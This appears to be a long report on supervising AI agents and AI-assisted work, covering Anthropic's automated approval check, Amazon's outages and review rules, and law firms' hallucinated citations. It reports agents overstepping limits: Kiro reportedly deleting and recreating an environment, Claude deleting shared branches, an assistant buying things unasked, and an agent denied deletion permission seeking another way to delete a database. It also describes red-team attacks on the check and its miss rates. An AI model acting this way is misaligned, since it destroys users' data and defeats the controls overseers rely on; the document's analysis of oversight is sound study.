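Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when people let it run longer. It reports that among business customers who adopted the automated check, users produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to want outside tests, and it paid for some. The safety company Apollo Research attacked the check with artificial examples of harmful behaviour, and Anthropic used the results to improve it, after which the check's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. But these tests measured only the check, and nobody outside the company has repeated the comparison with people.

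In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Simon Willison (2026) finds it easy to believe that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But he notes that the check still let through 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's broader claims about security. He prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm.

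The second objection is that the testers were working on someone else's code. A developer who has spent five years on a project may know that one folder holds the only copy of a client's records, and would have to explain its loss. The testers had neither that knowledge nor that worry. The 13.6% figure therefore probably underestimates what a careful developer would catch at work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the check, concedes that the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

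Yan's experiment also shows that the catch rate can be much higher than 13.6%. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who were asked to approve or refuse each action blocked 59.6% of these seven. The prompts described each action in plain words, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third deserved refusal. A coding session has none of these advantages. Together, the two results suggest that the catch rate depends heavily on what the prompts look like and how many there are.

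Anthropic responds to the objection about the testers with some evidence from real work. It had a model grade how serious any harm was in sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

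This comparison is weak because it covers only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged sessions with the automated check three times as often as the others, serious harm would be slightly more common overall in sessions with the check. Users also chose their own mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

A third objection is that dangerous commands are rare. Every tester faced one in a single session, while a developer might go months without seeing one. Rarity lowers p, and so the value of any check, but it doesn't make human review more useful relative to automated review. If anything, people probably pay less attention after months of harmless prompts than after an afternoon of them.

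False alarms matter more when dangerous actions are rare. In the earlier tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, there would be about 40 false alarms for every dangerous action. Most do little harm, because the agent usually finds another way or asks the user. But a user who sees only false alarms may start approving blocked actions without checking them, which would bring back approval fatigue.

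Real dangers may also be harder to recognise than the ones in the experiment. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 harmful actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions at Anthropic. Typically, Claude was trying to help but went further than the user wanted. For example, one user asked it to "clean up old branches" (old versions of the code), and it deleted branches from the shared server. Unlike the user, an automated check has to guess what such a request means.

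These objections don't make it likely that a tired developer catches most dangerous commands. But they leave open how much better than the testers a developer would do when rested, working on familiar code, and facing few approval prompts.

### Which actions need a person

If attention runs out, users have to decide where to direct it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that sending that person more actions to review can make the whole system less safe. This result comes from a model, not from observing people, but it is consistent with the fall from 17% to 5%.

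Sending people fewer prompts may not be enough to help them catch more unwanted actions. In another version of Yan's experiment, a model approved eight harmless actions automatically and left people to decide on the other ten. They blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, no better than the people who saw all 18. But both groups spent less than two and a half minutes on their decisions, on average, so there was little fatigue for fewer prompts to relieve.

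A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140. When the assistant asked about an unwanted action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision to a moment when the user may be less careful, even though it feels cautious.

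Salerno and colleagues argue that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, and that irreversible actions should require stronger warnings or an extra confirmation. This follows from the checking rule, since an easily reversed action has a small L. In the survey, 76.6% of developers said they already looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges.

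But the kind of action is only a rough guide. A command that deletes a temporary file may look almost the same as one that deletes the only copy of a contract. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Among the cases where the reports showed whether the harm was recoverable, 40% were unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to put right and 31% were easy to put right. These shares don't contradict the finding that 0.8% of actions are irreversible, because people are more likely to report disasters than minor annoyances.

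The researchers also found that a prompt often doesn't show what a command will do. A routine command to build a program can run hidden code that reads the user's private keys, and a developer could study the prompt for a minute without seeing anything wrong.

Their solution is to make more actions reversible. They built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them and lets the agent return to an earlier state. In 11 tests with hidden damage, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and made fewer requests to the user. But holding back file changes doesn't help if an agent leaks a password, because nobody can undo the leak.

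A team could use reversibility to divide up the work roughly as follows:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| **Edit code that has saved earlier versions** | Yes, in seconds | Let the agent proceed and review the finished change |
| **Delete files that have no backup** | No | Make a backup first, or ask a person |
| **Send confidential data outside the company** | No | Forbid it in advance |
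| **Change a live system that customers use** | Sometimes, but harm may begin at once | Have a person review it beforehand |

The last row matches Anthropic's recommendation that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even with the automated check as the default. Developers seem to agree, since 65% of those in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

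The arithmetic also supports this. If the loss in the earlier example were $2 million instead of $20,000, adding the testers' review would avoid about $1,140 more in expected loss than the automated check alone, which is well worth $200 of a developer's time. But about $21,000 of expected loss would remain per 1,000 prompts, so a company with that much at stake needs a reviewer who does far better than the testers. The company could improve the odds by sending that reviewer only a few requests a week, each with a plain explanation of what will change and how to reverse it.

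## Amazon's disputed rule on senior approval

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would need a more senior engineer to approve any change they made with AI. The report followed a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site. Amazon denied introducing such a rule, so there are no results to show whether it worked. But studies of code review suggest that senior engineers would struggle to check that many changes carefully, and that they would do more good by focusing on the changes that could cause the most damage.

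### From a deleted environment to a briefing note

The first incident, in mid-December 2025, affected Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business, use to track their spending. According to the Financial Times, engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the software ran. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) quotes the newspaper's account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter and put the interruption at 13 hours.

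Amazon replied in February 2026 that the cause was human error, as someone had set up access permissions wrongly. It said this could have happened with any tool or by hand. The interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Its reply does not mention the deletion Kiro reportedly carried out. The two explanations are compatible, because if an engineer gives an agent permission to delete an environment and the agent deletes it, both the permission and the agent's decision contributed.

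On 2 March, Amazon's shopping site showed wrong delivery times at checkout, and the company reportedly lost 120,000 orders as a result. On 5 March, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* puts the reported loss from that outage at 6.3 million orders. Amazon said at the time that a software code deployment had caused the trouble.

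Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the site's infrastructure, then asked staff to attend a normally optional meeting on 10 March. The Financial Times saw a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" (wide effects) and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The newspaper said the note also contained the rule on senior approval. The Decoder pointed out that Amazon already had ordinary code reviews, so only the special approval for AI-assisted work would have been new. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the reference to AI-assisted changes was deleted before the meeting.

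Amazon rejected much of this. It said only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI "false". Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Proceed with caution’* that Amazon also told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes.

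| | Amazon confirms | Journalists reported | Amazon denies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost Explorer, December 2025** | An interruption in one region after an error in access permissions | Kiro deleted and recreated an environment | That AI was the cause, or that a second incident affected AWS |
| **Shopping site, March 2026** | Several unrelated incidents, one involving advice from an AI tool | An internal note linked a trend of incidents to AI-assisted changes | That AI-written code played a part in any of them |
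| **Senior approval** | No such rule | The briefing note required it for junior and mid-level engineers | That it introduced any new approval rule for engineers working with AI |

A separate report, which may explain part of the disagreement, described a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 of the shopping site's most important systems, including ordering and payments. Particle.news' *Amazon Imposes 90-Day Code Safety Reset After Retail Outages* lists two-person reviews, compulsory documentation of changes and audits by executives. These measures depend on which system an engineer changes, not on the engineer's rank or use of AI. Amazon may have considered a rule based on rank and then adopted one based on risk, or the briefing note may have described a narrower rule than the newspaper understood. Amazon has not published anything that shows which explanation is correct.

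### Would a senior engineer have stopped these errors?

The best argument for senior approval is that experienced engineers know things about a system that nobody has written down. In the wiki incident, the AI tool inferred bad advice from the old page, and a less experienced engineer had little reason to doubt it. Someone who had helped replace the old procedure might have recognised the mistake at once.

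But the reported rule might not have covered that incident, because an engineer who reads an AI tool's advice and then makes the change by hand may not think of the change as AI-assisted. The rule might not have prevented the Cost Explorer interruption either, because an agent that can change a running system may do damage before a senior engineer sees any code. After that interruption, Amazon required peer review for access to production, the systems customers use. That review happens before the damage, and the reviewer does not have to be more senior than the person being reviewed.

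Another argument for senior approval is that it makes a named person responsible. Orosz thinks the engineer who lets the agent run without limits, not the agent, should be responsible, just as nobody blames a text editor for a bad line of code. Requiring a senior's approval may weaken that responsibility, because a junior who expects a senior to check everything may check less, and the senior may assume that the junior has already tested the change.

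Amazon's security team assigns responsibility differently. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, explains in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* (June 2026) that each agent has its own identity. The logs record which employee an agent acted for, and that employee remains responsible for what it does. The company therefore knows whom to ask after a failure, but this can prevent failures only if responsibility makes people more careful beforehand.

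### How much senior engineers can review

The practical objection is that a thorough review can take almost as long as writing the code. A reviewer who reads only the changed lines may miss an effect on another system. To find that effect, the reviewer has to work out how the two systems fit together, which is much of the work the author should have done.

Suppose eight junior and mid-level engineers each submit ten AI-assisted changes a week, and two seniors split the reviews equally and approve them all. At 45 minutes per change, the reviews would take 60 hours a week, or 30 hours each. If each senior has only eight hours a week for reviewing, they can spend 12 minutes on each change.

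Eight hours a week of code review is realistic. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers with heavy reviewing loads and surveyed 2,590 others at a large software company in July and August. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on reviews. Developers described more and larger changes, pressure to work faster, and people submitting code without taking enough care over it. The researchers warn that these conditions can tire reviewers and lead them to skim or skip reviews.

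AI reviewers may not solve the problem. Respondents who used AI for reviewing found it no easier to keep up than those who didn't. The tools may still save time if the people furthest behind are the most likely to try them. Respondents said that AI made their reviews better and faster, but that may not be enough when AI also increases the number of changes to review.

Senior developers' time was already under pressure when AI tools were much weaker. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studied Microsoft's open-source projects after the coding assistant GitHub Copilot became available as a preview in June 2021. It compared projects in languages that Copilot officially supported with projects in other languages. The least active contributors submitted 17.7% more changes. The most active contributors, who do most of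 the approving, reviewed 6.5% more code, while their own contributions fell by 19%.

A rule on senior approval would deliberately create a similar pattern, in which less experienced people produce more and experts write less because they have more to check. Copilot in 2021 mostly suggested short pieces of code, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's agents, which can write an entire change. The direction of the effect may well be the same, and the work an expert gives up to do the checking should be counted in c, the cost of the check.

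Amazon would also need enough senior engineers to do the reviews. It laid off about 14,000 corporate employees in October 2025 and 16,000 in January 2026, though many of those in the first round were middle managers rather than senior engineers. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* criticizes the company for wanting more oversight from fewer people.

### Longer reviews, faster merges and unknown defects

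Research is mixed on whether AI-written code takes longer to review. One analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of comments with AI-generated code than with human-written code. Chen and Stratton's study of firms that adopted coding tools found that reviews took longer once agents arrived.

Yet *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects accepted agents' changes faster on average than people's, although changes from four of the five agents drew more comments. The agents' changes may have been smaller and simpler.

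Quick acceptance may also mean that nobody reviewed the change carefully. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined changes that AI agents proposed to popular open-source projects and found that 84% had no recorded review or were reviewed only by AI. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment. Still, average review times don't measure how long a careful review takes if many changes never get one.

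Human reviewers do seem to add something. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 proposed changes and found that projects accepted 68.4% of those reviewed only by people but 45.2% of those reviewed only by AI. Contributors abandoned about 22% of the first group and 35% of the second. Among 98 rejected or abandoned changes that only AI had reviewed, about 60% had received reviews in the lowest band for useful comments.

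These figures don't measure how many defects the reviewers found. A stricter reviewer might accept fewer changes, and maintainers may have chosen to review the more promising ones themselves. A company could estimate d, the chance that a senior catches an error, by planting known faults in test changes, much as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. It could then compare the share of faults that seniors and peers catch. Some of the test changes should come late in a long session, because Brandwine says of people who repeatedly approve agents' actions that "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

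### What a rejected change can teach

A senior who rejects a change could give its author information that the AI tool lacks. If the senior explains that restarting one service will overload another, the junior learns about both the system and the tool's limits. Many users of AI lack this kind of feedback. But the feedback may be worth the delay only if the junior remembers the lesson and applies it to the next change.

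In Newman and colleagues' survey, 50% of respondents agreed that code review was now less valuable for learning new ways of coding, and 28% disagreed. More respondents agreed than disagreed that code authors now discuss designs with them less before submitting a change. A junior developer may therefore hear a senior's first objection only after an agent has written all the code.

Many authors also use agents to respond to reviewers. Some reviewers told the researchers this made them feel freer to criticise small faults, because nobody would take the comments personally. But an author who passes a comment straight to an agent may get the code approved without understanding what was wrong. The programmers who repeatedly had AI fix their errors while learning the Trio library scored lowest on the quiz afterwards.

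What juniors learn from review also depends on what the comments cover. Studies cited in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that reviewers of agents' code commented on documentation, structure, style, testing and security. A junior learns much less about when to distrust AI from a correction to a variable's name than from an explanation of why the code passed its tests despite a security flaw.

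A company that wants approval to double as training could ask juniors to explain, before the review, what a change might break and how they tested it. The senior would then correct the junior's reasoning as well as the agent's code. Reviews would take longer, so seniors could do this only if they had fewer changes to approve.

### Rank or risk

A rule based on rank is easy to apply, because the company already knows who is junior. But rank is a rough guide to p, the chance of an error. A senior who has just moved to an unfamiliar system may know less about it than a junior who has worked on it for two years, yet only the junior would need a senior's approval, even for a minor change such as a new colour for a button on an internal page.

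Deciding what counts as "AI-assisted" is harder still. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon's leaders wanted 80% of developers to use its AI coding tool every week. If most engineers use AI for most of their work, the rule covers nearly everything that juniors submit. It also gives juniors a reason to keep quiet about using AI when a deadline is close, and AI use is easier to hide than a change's effect on the payment system.

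Under a rule based on risk, the two seniors in the earlier example might review only the riskiest 16 of the 80 changes, spending an hour on each instead of 12 minutes on each of the 80. If an hour's review catches 60% of serious errors and a 12-minute review catches 20%, reviewing by risk prevents more harm as long as those 16 changes account for more than a third of the harm expected from all 80. If they account for 70%, the seniors prevent 42% of the expected harm instead of 20%.

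Choosing the right fifth is difficult, but simple information can help. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) used details such as the type of file and the size of the change to predict which of 33,707 changes by agents would take the most effort to review. The 20% that its model ranked highest contained 69% of the high-effort changes.

However, a change that takes more effort to review may carry less risk. A very large change to an unused test program may take days to review and harm nobody, while a one-line change to prices can lose a lot of money in an hour. A company also has to consider which systems a change can affect, as Amazon reportedly did with its list of 335 critical systems.

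Such a list can fail if the person classifying systems lacks the knowledge that senior approval is meant to provide. For example, they may class a minor system as low risk because they don't know it supplies data to the checkout. Seniors could therefore be more useful deciding which systems belong on the list, and updating it after each incident, than approving every change by a junior. Tracing what the checkout depends on once would improve many later decisions.

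Newman and colleagues' respondents also found it helpful to move more of the work to authors. The researchers recommend that authors get an AI review and fix the problems it finds before asking a person to review the change. This could raise d without using senior staff's time, leaving them free to consider whether the change is a good idea. Of the developers surveyed, 71% said their reviewing had already shifted towards such questions.

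### Smaller errors that are easier to undo

Approval can only reduce the chance that an error reaches customers. Engineers can also limit the harm from the errors that get through. For an outage, a rough formula is

loss = orders lost per hour if everyone is affected × share of customers affected × hours until the fault is undone.

If the reported figures for 5 March are right, Amazon lost roughly a million orders an hour for six hours. Even if a senior reviewer caught 60% of such faults, Amazon would still lose an average of about 2.5 million orders for each faulty change submitted. Changing the other terms in the formula can reduce losses much more.

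With staged release, engineers first send a change to a small group of customers and expand the group only if nothing goes wrong. If engineers had released the faulty change to 1% of customers and withdrawn it after half an hour, Amazon would have lost about 5,000 orders. Automatic rollback restores the previous version when error rates rise or orders fall sharply. If it had done so within five minutes of a full release, Amazon would have lost about 83,000 orders. With both measures, it would have lost about 800.

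These figures assume that the fault appears immediately and affects all customers equally, and that the old version still works. Amazon has not published enough about the outage to show whether either method would have worked or was already in place.

Restricting how much one change can affect limits the damage even when nobody notices a fault quickly. For example, an engineer's permissions might cover only one region, or an agent might be able to edit an environment but not delete it. Amazon's account of the wiki incident supports this approach, because Amazon blamed systems that let a user's error have "broader impact than it should have". Amazon says the Cost Explorer interruption also began with wrongly configured permissions.

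Brandwine says Amazon forbids some destructive actions outright, caps each agent's access, and narrows that access further to suit the task. These limits need to be enforceable because an agent may fixate on one plan, such as upgrading a database by deleting and recreating it. When Amazon tells the agent that it lacks permission to delete the database, the agent looks for another way to delete it. Explaining that the deletion would harm a live system works much better, but Brandwine says none of these measures is foolproof.

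| Measure | How it reduces the harm | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Senior approval by rank** | May catch an error before release | Seniors run out of time, and their own errors get through |
| **Approval by risk** | Gives the most dangerous changes a longer review | Someone classes a dangerous change as safe |
| **Limits on reach** | Keep an error within one region, system or set of permissions | A shared system carries the error further |
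| **Staged release** | Exposes few customers at first | The fault appears only after everyone has the change |
| **Automatic rollback** | Shortens the time until the old version returns | Nothing detects the fault, or the change has destroyed data |

*AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a repair that Microsoft released in July to the servers in front of Microsoft 365. The repair contained a bug that made servers lock up under a particular kind of load. The bug was in use worldwide for more than three months before it contributed to an outage in November. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with it. Staged release would probably have let this bug through, because small groups of customers might never have produced the load that triggered it.

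Rollback is also harder after three months, because engineers may have built other changes on top of the faulty one. Restoring old code does not bring back a deleted database or cancel an order that has shipped at the wrong price. Those cases need backups or a person's approval beforehand.

Limiting the damage from errors also reduces the number of changes that justify a senior's time. Suppose a 45-minute review costs $75, one change in 50 contains a serious error, and the senior catches 60% of these errors. The review is then worth its cost only if a serious error would cost more than $75 / (0.02 × 0.6) = $6,250. Without limits, an error in even a modest change to the checkout might cost more than that. With staged release and a working rollback, errors in many changes would cost less, and a colleague's review or a good set of tests might be enough.

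### Pressure to use AI

Whatever approval rule a company chooses, engineers also respond to how it judges their work. In October 2026 Amazon published a memo to its software engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026). The memo says it is best to judge engineers by long-term outcomes. It calls measures such as AI usage and the number of code changes "deeply flawed" and warns that using them as targets could do harm, but says they still correlate well with the results Amazon wants.

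*A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* (Neely, 2026) reports that the memo also tells engineers that if current AI tools don't help with their work, this is "a finding, not a failing". The memo asks them to record why and tell their colleagues. If many engineers did this honestly, a team could map where AI is reliable in its own systems and use the map to decide which changes need a senior's review. But Neely notes that the memo also recommends looking at the 10% of engineers who use AI least, to find teams that are not adopting it. An engineer who stops using AI on the checkout system because it keeps making mistakes there may show up in the same figures as one who never tried it.

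## Law firms and invented citations

Lawyers have to support their requests to a court by citing statutes or earlier decisions. AI models sometimes cite decisions that don't exist, with invented names, dates and page numbers. Anyone with access to a legal database can check a citation in a few minutes, and the other side in a lawsuit has a strong incentive to do so. A lawyer caught filing a false citation may be fined, removed from the case or disciplined by the bar, and the signature on the document shows who is responsible. So lawyers often find out quickly whether an AI model's output was correct, while most users don't.

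The first widely reported case was Mata v. Avianca in 2023. A passenger's lawyers in New York cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer did the research, and a colleague signed the filing without reading the cases. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, recounts that one invented decision listed a real judge on its panel. The trial judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

Under the checking rule, lawyers should almost certainly look up citations from an AI. If a lawyer who charges $400 an hour takes three minutes to look one up, the check costs $20. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ordered a lawyer in October 2026 to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem. Even if only one false citation in ten led to a bill that size, checking would save money on average whenever more than about one citation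 in 200 was false.

AI tools have done much worse than that in tests. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites studies in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, and general-purpose models on at least 58%. It also cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. The models of autumn 2026 may do better, but a three-minute check would still be worthwhile unless they had improved enormously.

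### Who has to check

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies its existing model rules to generative AI. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their AI tools can and can't do, but they don't have to become AI experts. They must check the output as closely as the tool and the task require. Together, these requirements come close to a duty to know which tasks the tool handles reliably. Managing lawyers must set clear policies on the use of AI, and supervising lawyers must make reasonable efforts to see that the people under them meet their professional duties.

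In 2025, the High Court in England decided two cases together in *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank*. In the first, a barrister had cited decisions that did not exist, and in the second, a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Senior judges fire warning over misuse of AI before courts*, the judges said lawyers must check AI research even when somebody else did it, just as they must check a trainee's work. They also told managing partners and heads of chambers (the groups in which barristers practise) to take "practical and effective measures" against misuse. The law firm CMS points out that a court may now ask what those leaders did to prevent misuse.

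Rules proposed or adopted in 2026 deal more specifically with citations. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that Texas has proposed a rule under which anyone who signs a filing represents that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a similar rule in a third state. Ahmed and Akhter's *Managing AI at the coalface* reports that in England the Civil Justice Council has set up a working group to consider whether court procedure should change.

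### How three lawyers filed five false citations

Butler Snow, a large American law firm, had rules on AI use well before it got into trouble. In June 2023 it warned all its lawyers that AI output "can appear perfectly researched and logical" and still be wholly wrong. Anyone who wanted to use AI for research needed written permission from their practice group leader and had to check the results by traditional methods. The firm also had an AI committee and a team of experienced litigators, according to Artigliere (2025) in *When AI Policies Fail*.

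In May 2025 the firm was defending a former head of Alabama's prison system against a lawsuit by a prisoner, Frankie Johnson. It filed two routine motions that contained five false citations between them. The US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025) sets out what each lawyer did:

| Lawyer | What he did | What he took for granted |
|---|---|---|
| **William Cranford**, who worked under the other two | Drafted both motions, corrected grammar and typing errors in the edited versions, then signed and filed them | His supervisors' citations did not need checking |
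| **Matthew Reeves**, partner and assistant group leader | Added citations from ChatGPT while reviewing the drafts | The legal points were well established |
| **William Lunsford**, partner and group leader | Did not read the first motion; skimmed the second and replied within about 15 minutes | Reeves had reviewed the second motion, and whoever adds a citation verifies it |

Reeves sent back his edits to the second motion at 2:45 on a Sunday morning. Lunsford looked mainly at the facts and the bold headings that evening, and Cranford filed the motion the next day. Johnson's lawyers reported the false citations three days later. Judge Anna Manasco wrote that even a spot check would have revealed the problem. All four disputed citations in the first motion were false, so looking up any one of them would have exposed it.

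The firm relied on senior lawyers to correct junior ones, and nobody was assigned to check what a senior added. Journalists reported that Amazon required senior staff to approve AI-assisted work by juniors, a rule that would have had the same gap.

Reeves's expertise may have made the mistake more likely. Butler Snow (2025) told the court that Reeves had used ChatGPT to find support for a point he already understood to be settled law. He was right about the law, and the firm later found real authorities for the same points. But a lawyer can know that a legal point is correct without knowing whether a particular case exists. Judge Manasco called the existence of real authorities "pure luck" and refused to reduce the sanction on that basis. She reasoned that a reduction would tempt other lawyers who were sure of their conclusions to use AI without checking.

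### Why three names gave so little protection

Lunsford told the court that in more than ten years he had never known Reeves to add a citation without validating it. The judge replied that Lunsford had no apparent basis for saying so, because he assumed that other people checked.

Butler Snow hired another firm, Morgan Lewis, to examine the filings these lawyers had appeared on since April 2023 in Alabama's federal courts and the federal appeals court above them. Twenty-eight Morgan Lewis lawyers verified more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other invented authority. Colleagues who trusted Reeves's citations would have been right almost every time, until he took some from ChatGPT without telling them. His additions to the second motion weren't marked as changes. A colleague's good record is weak evidence once the colleague changes how they work, and a reviewer who doesn't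 know about the change can't allow for it.

Sharing a check among several people can also make it weaker, because each may rely on the others to do it. Suppose that looking up a citation always exposes a fake, and that a lawyer who knows nobody else will check looks up nine citations in ten. One fake in ten then gets through. If three lawyers each expect the others to check, and each looks up only one citation in ten, chosen independently, a fake gets through about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

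The permission rule had a different weakness. A group leader who received no requests could not tell whether nobody was using ChatGPT or people were using it without asking. Lunsford said he had never received a request to use it for research. Reeves had used ChatGPT at work for background on a witness and for a survey of prison policies, and he knew about the firm's restrictions.

After the incident, the firm promised new training for everyone and a protocol requiring someone to confirm, before filing, that each authority exists, is accurate and is relevant. It also said it needed to tell junior lawyers clearly that they must verify anything they sign, even if a senior lawyer sent it. This addresses the gap in the old system, but a junior may find it awkward to check a partner's work uninvited. Naming one person to check the citations in each filing would make this easier, because checking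 a partner's work would be routine and would not suggest distrust.

Judge Manasco publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar. They also had to send her order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in every pending case, and to every lawyer at their firm. She released the firm because it had acted reasonably to prevent the misuse.

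She had some trouble finding a rule that the three had broken. The main federal rule on signing court papers does not apply to motions about the exchange of evidence, and Alabama's rule on candour forbids only knowing falsehoods. She relied instead on the court's inherent authority, which required her to find conduct equivalent to bad faith. Judges would not need to make that finding in courts that adopt a rule like the one Texas has proposed.

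### Training and a second review at Sullivan & Cromwell

In April 2026 the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for an emergency motion that contained AI hallucinations. Its precautions were stricter than Butler Snow's. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* quotes the firm's letter, which said that lawyers had to complete two training modules before getting access to AI tools, and that the firm tracked their completion. The firm taught them to "trust nothing and verify everything".

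The firm's separate process for reviewing citations also failed. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026) counts roughly 40 corrections across the motion and related documents. The errors corrected included wrong page and volume numbers and quotations that were not in the cited cases. People had made some of the mistakes themselves, and the reviewers missed those too. Andrew Dietderich, the partner who wrote the letter, took responsibility for missing the errors, but the press accounts do not identify the drafter or the reviewers. It is therefore unclear whether each relied on the other, as at Butler Snow, or somebody checked the citations badly under the pressure of an emergency.

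The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, pointed out the errors to Sullivan & Cromwell. Earlier in 2026, Boies Schiller lawyers had apologised for missing hallucinated content in a filing against Amazon. A lawyer at another firm on their side had produced the content with AI. People probably check an opponent's brief more carefully than an ally's, which they expect to be correct, though these two cases are weak evidence because different lawyers may have worked on them. Before filing a brief, a firm could ask a lawyer who had no part in writing it to look for mistakes as an opponent would.

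Above the Law recommends a more laborious process, in which a junior prints out the cases and checks every line, and then a mid-level lawyer repeats the check. The second check would catch errors the first missed, provided the mid-level lawyer opened the cases instead of relying on the junior's ticks.

### What more than 2,000 recorded cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, maintains a database of decisions about hallucinated material in court cases around the world. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December 2025, with about 90% of the decisions written that year. By early May 2026, Charlotin had identified 1,398. Vaquill (2026), a legal software company, reports that the list had reached 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 from the United States. The list grew by about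 five cases a day both before and after May. Some of the additions were older decisions, so the list's growth is an imperfect measure of how fast the problem is growing.

The database normally includes a case only if a court has found, or at least implied, that somebody relied on hallucinated material. It leaves out false citations that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer corrected before filing. It also can't show how often AI research goes wrong, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI. If the number of such filings grew tenfold while the share with false citations fell by four-fifths, the number of cases would still double. Judges and opponents may also be catching a larger share of false citations than in 2023, and Charlotin himself has developed an automated checker.

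Of the 50 newest entries in early May 2026, 28 concerned people representing themselves and 18 concerned lawyers. Most of the others involved judges, a prosecutor or an arbitrator. As *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) explains, people without a lawyer lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. Because total counts include these people, they overstate how badly the legal profession is learning, though 18 cases involving lawyers in two weeks is still worrying.

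### Juniors, seniors and lawyers on their own

The database does not record lawyers' experience, so there are no systematic figures on whether the lawyers in these cases tend to be junior or senior. Law360 reports that the cases often involve solo practitioners and small firms, but gives no numbers. This is plausible, since a lawyer working alone has no colleague to check a draft. Large firms may also catch more of their errors before a court does, and small firms may handle more of the lawsuits in which AI is used.

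Both experienced and inexperienced lawyers have submitted invented citations. The lawyer who used ChatGPT in Mata had practised for about 30 years, and the one who used it at Butler Snow was a partner. The barrister in Ayinde was so inexperienced that the High Court raised questions about how others had supervised her and assigned her work. Senior lawyers knew enough to recognise a doubtful case, but that didn't make them check, and their seniority made colleagues less likely to check for them.

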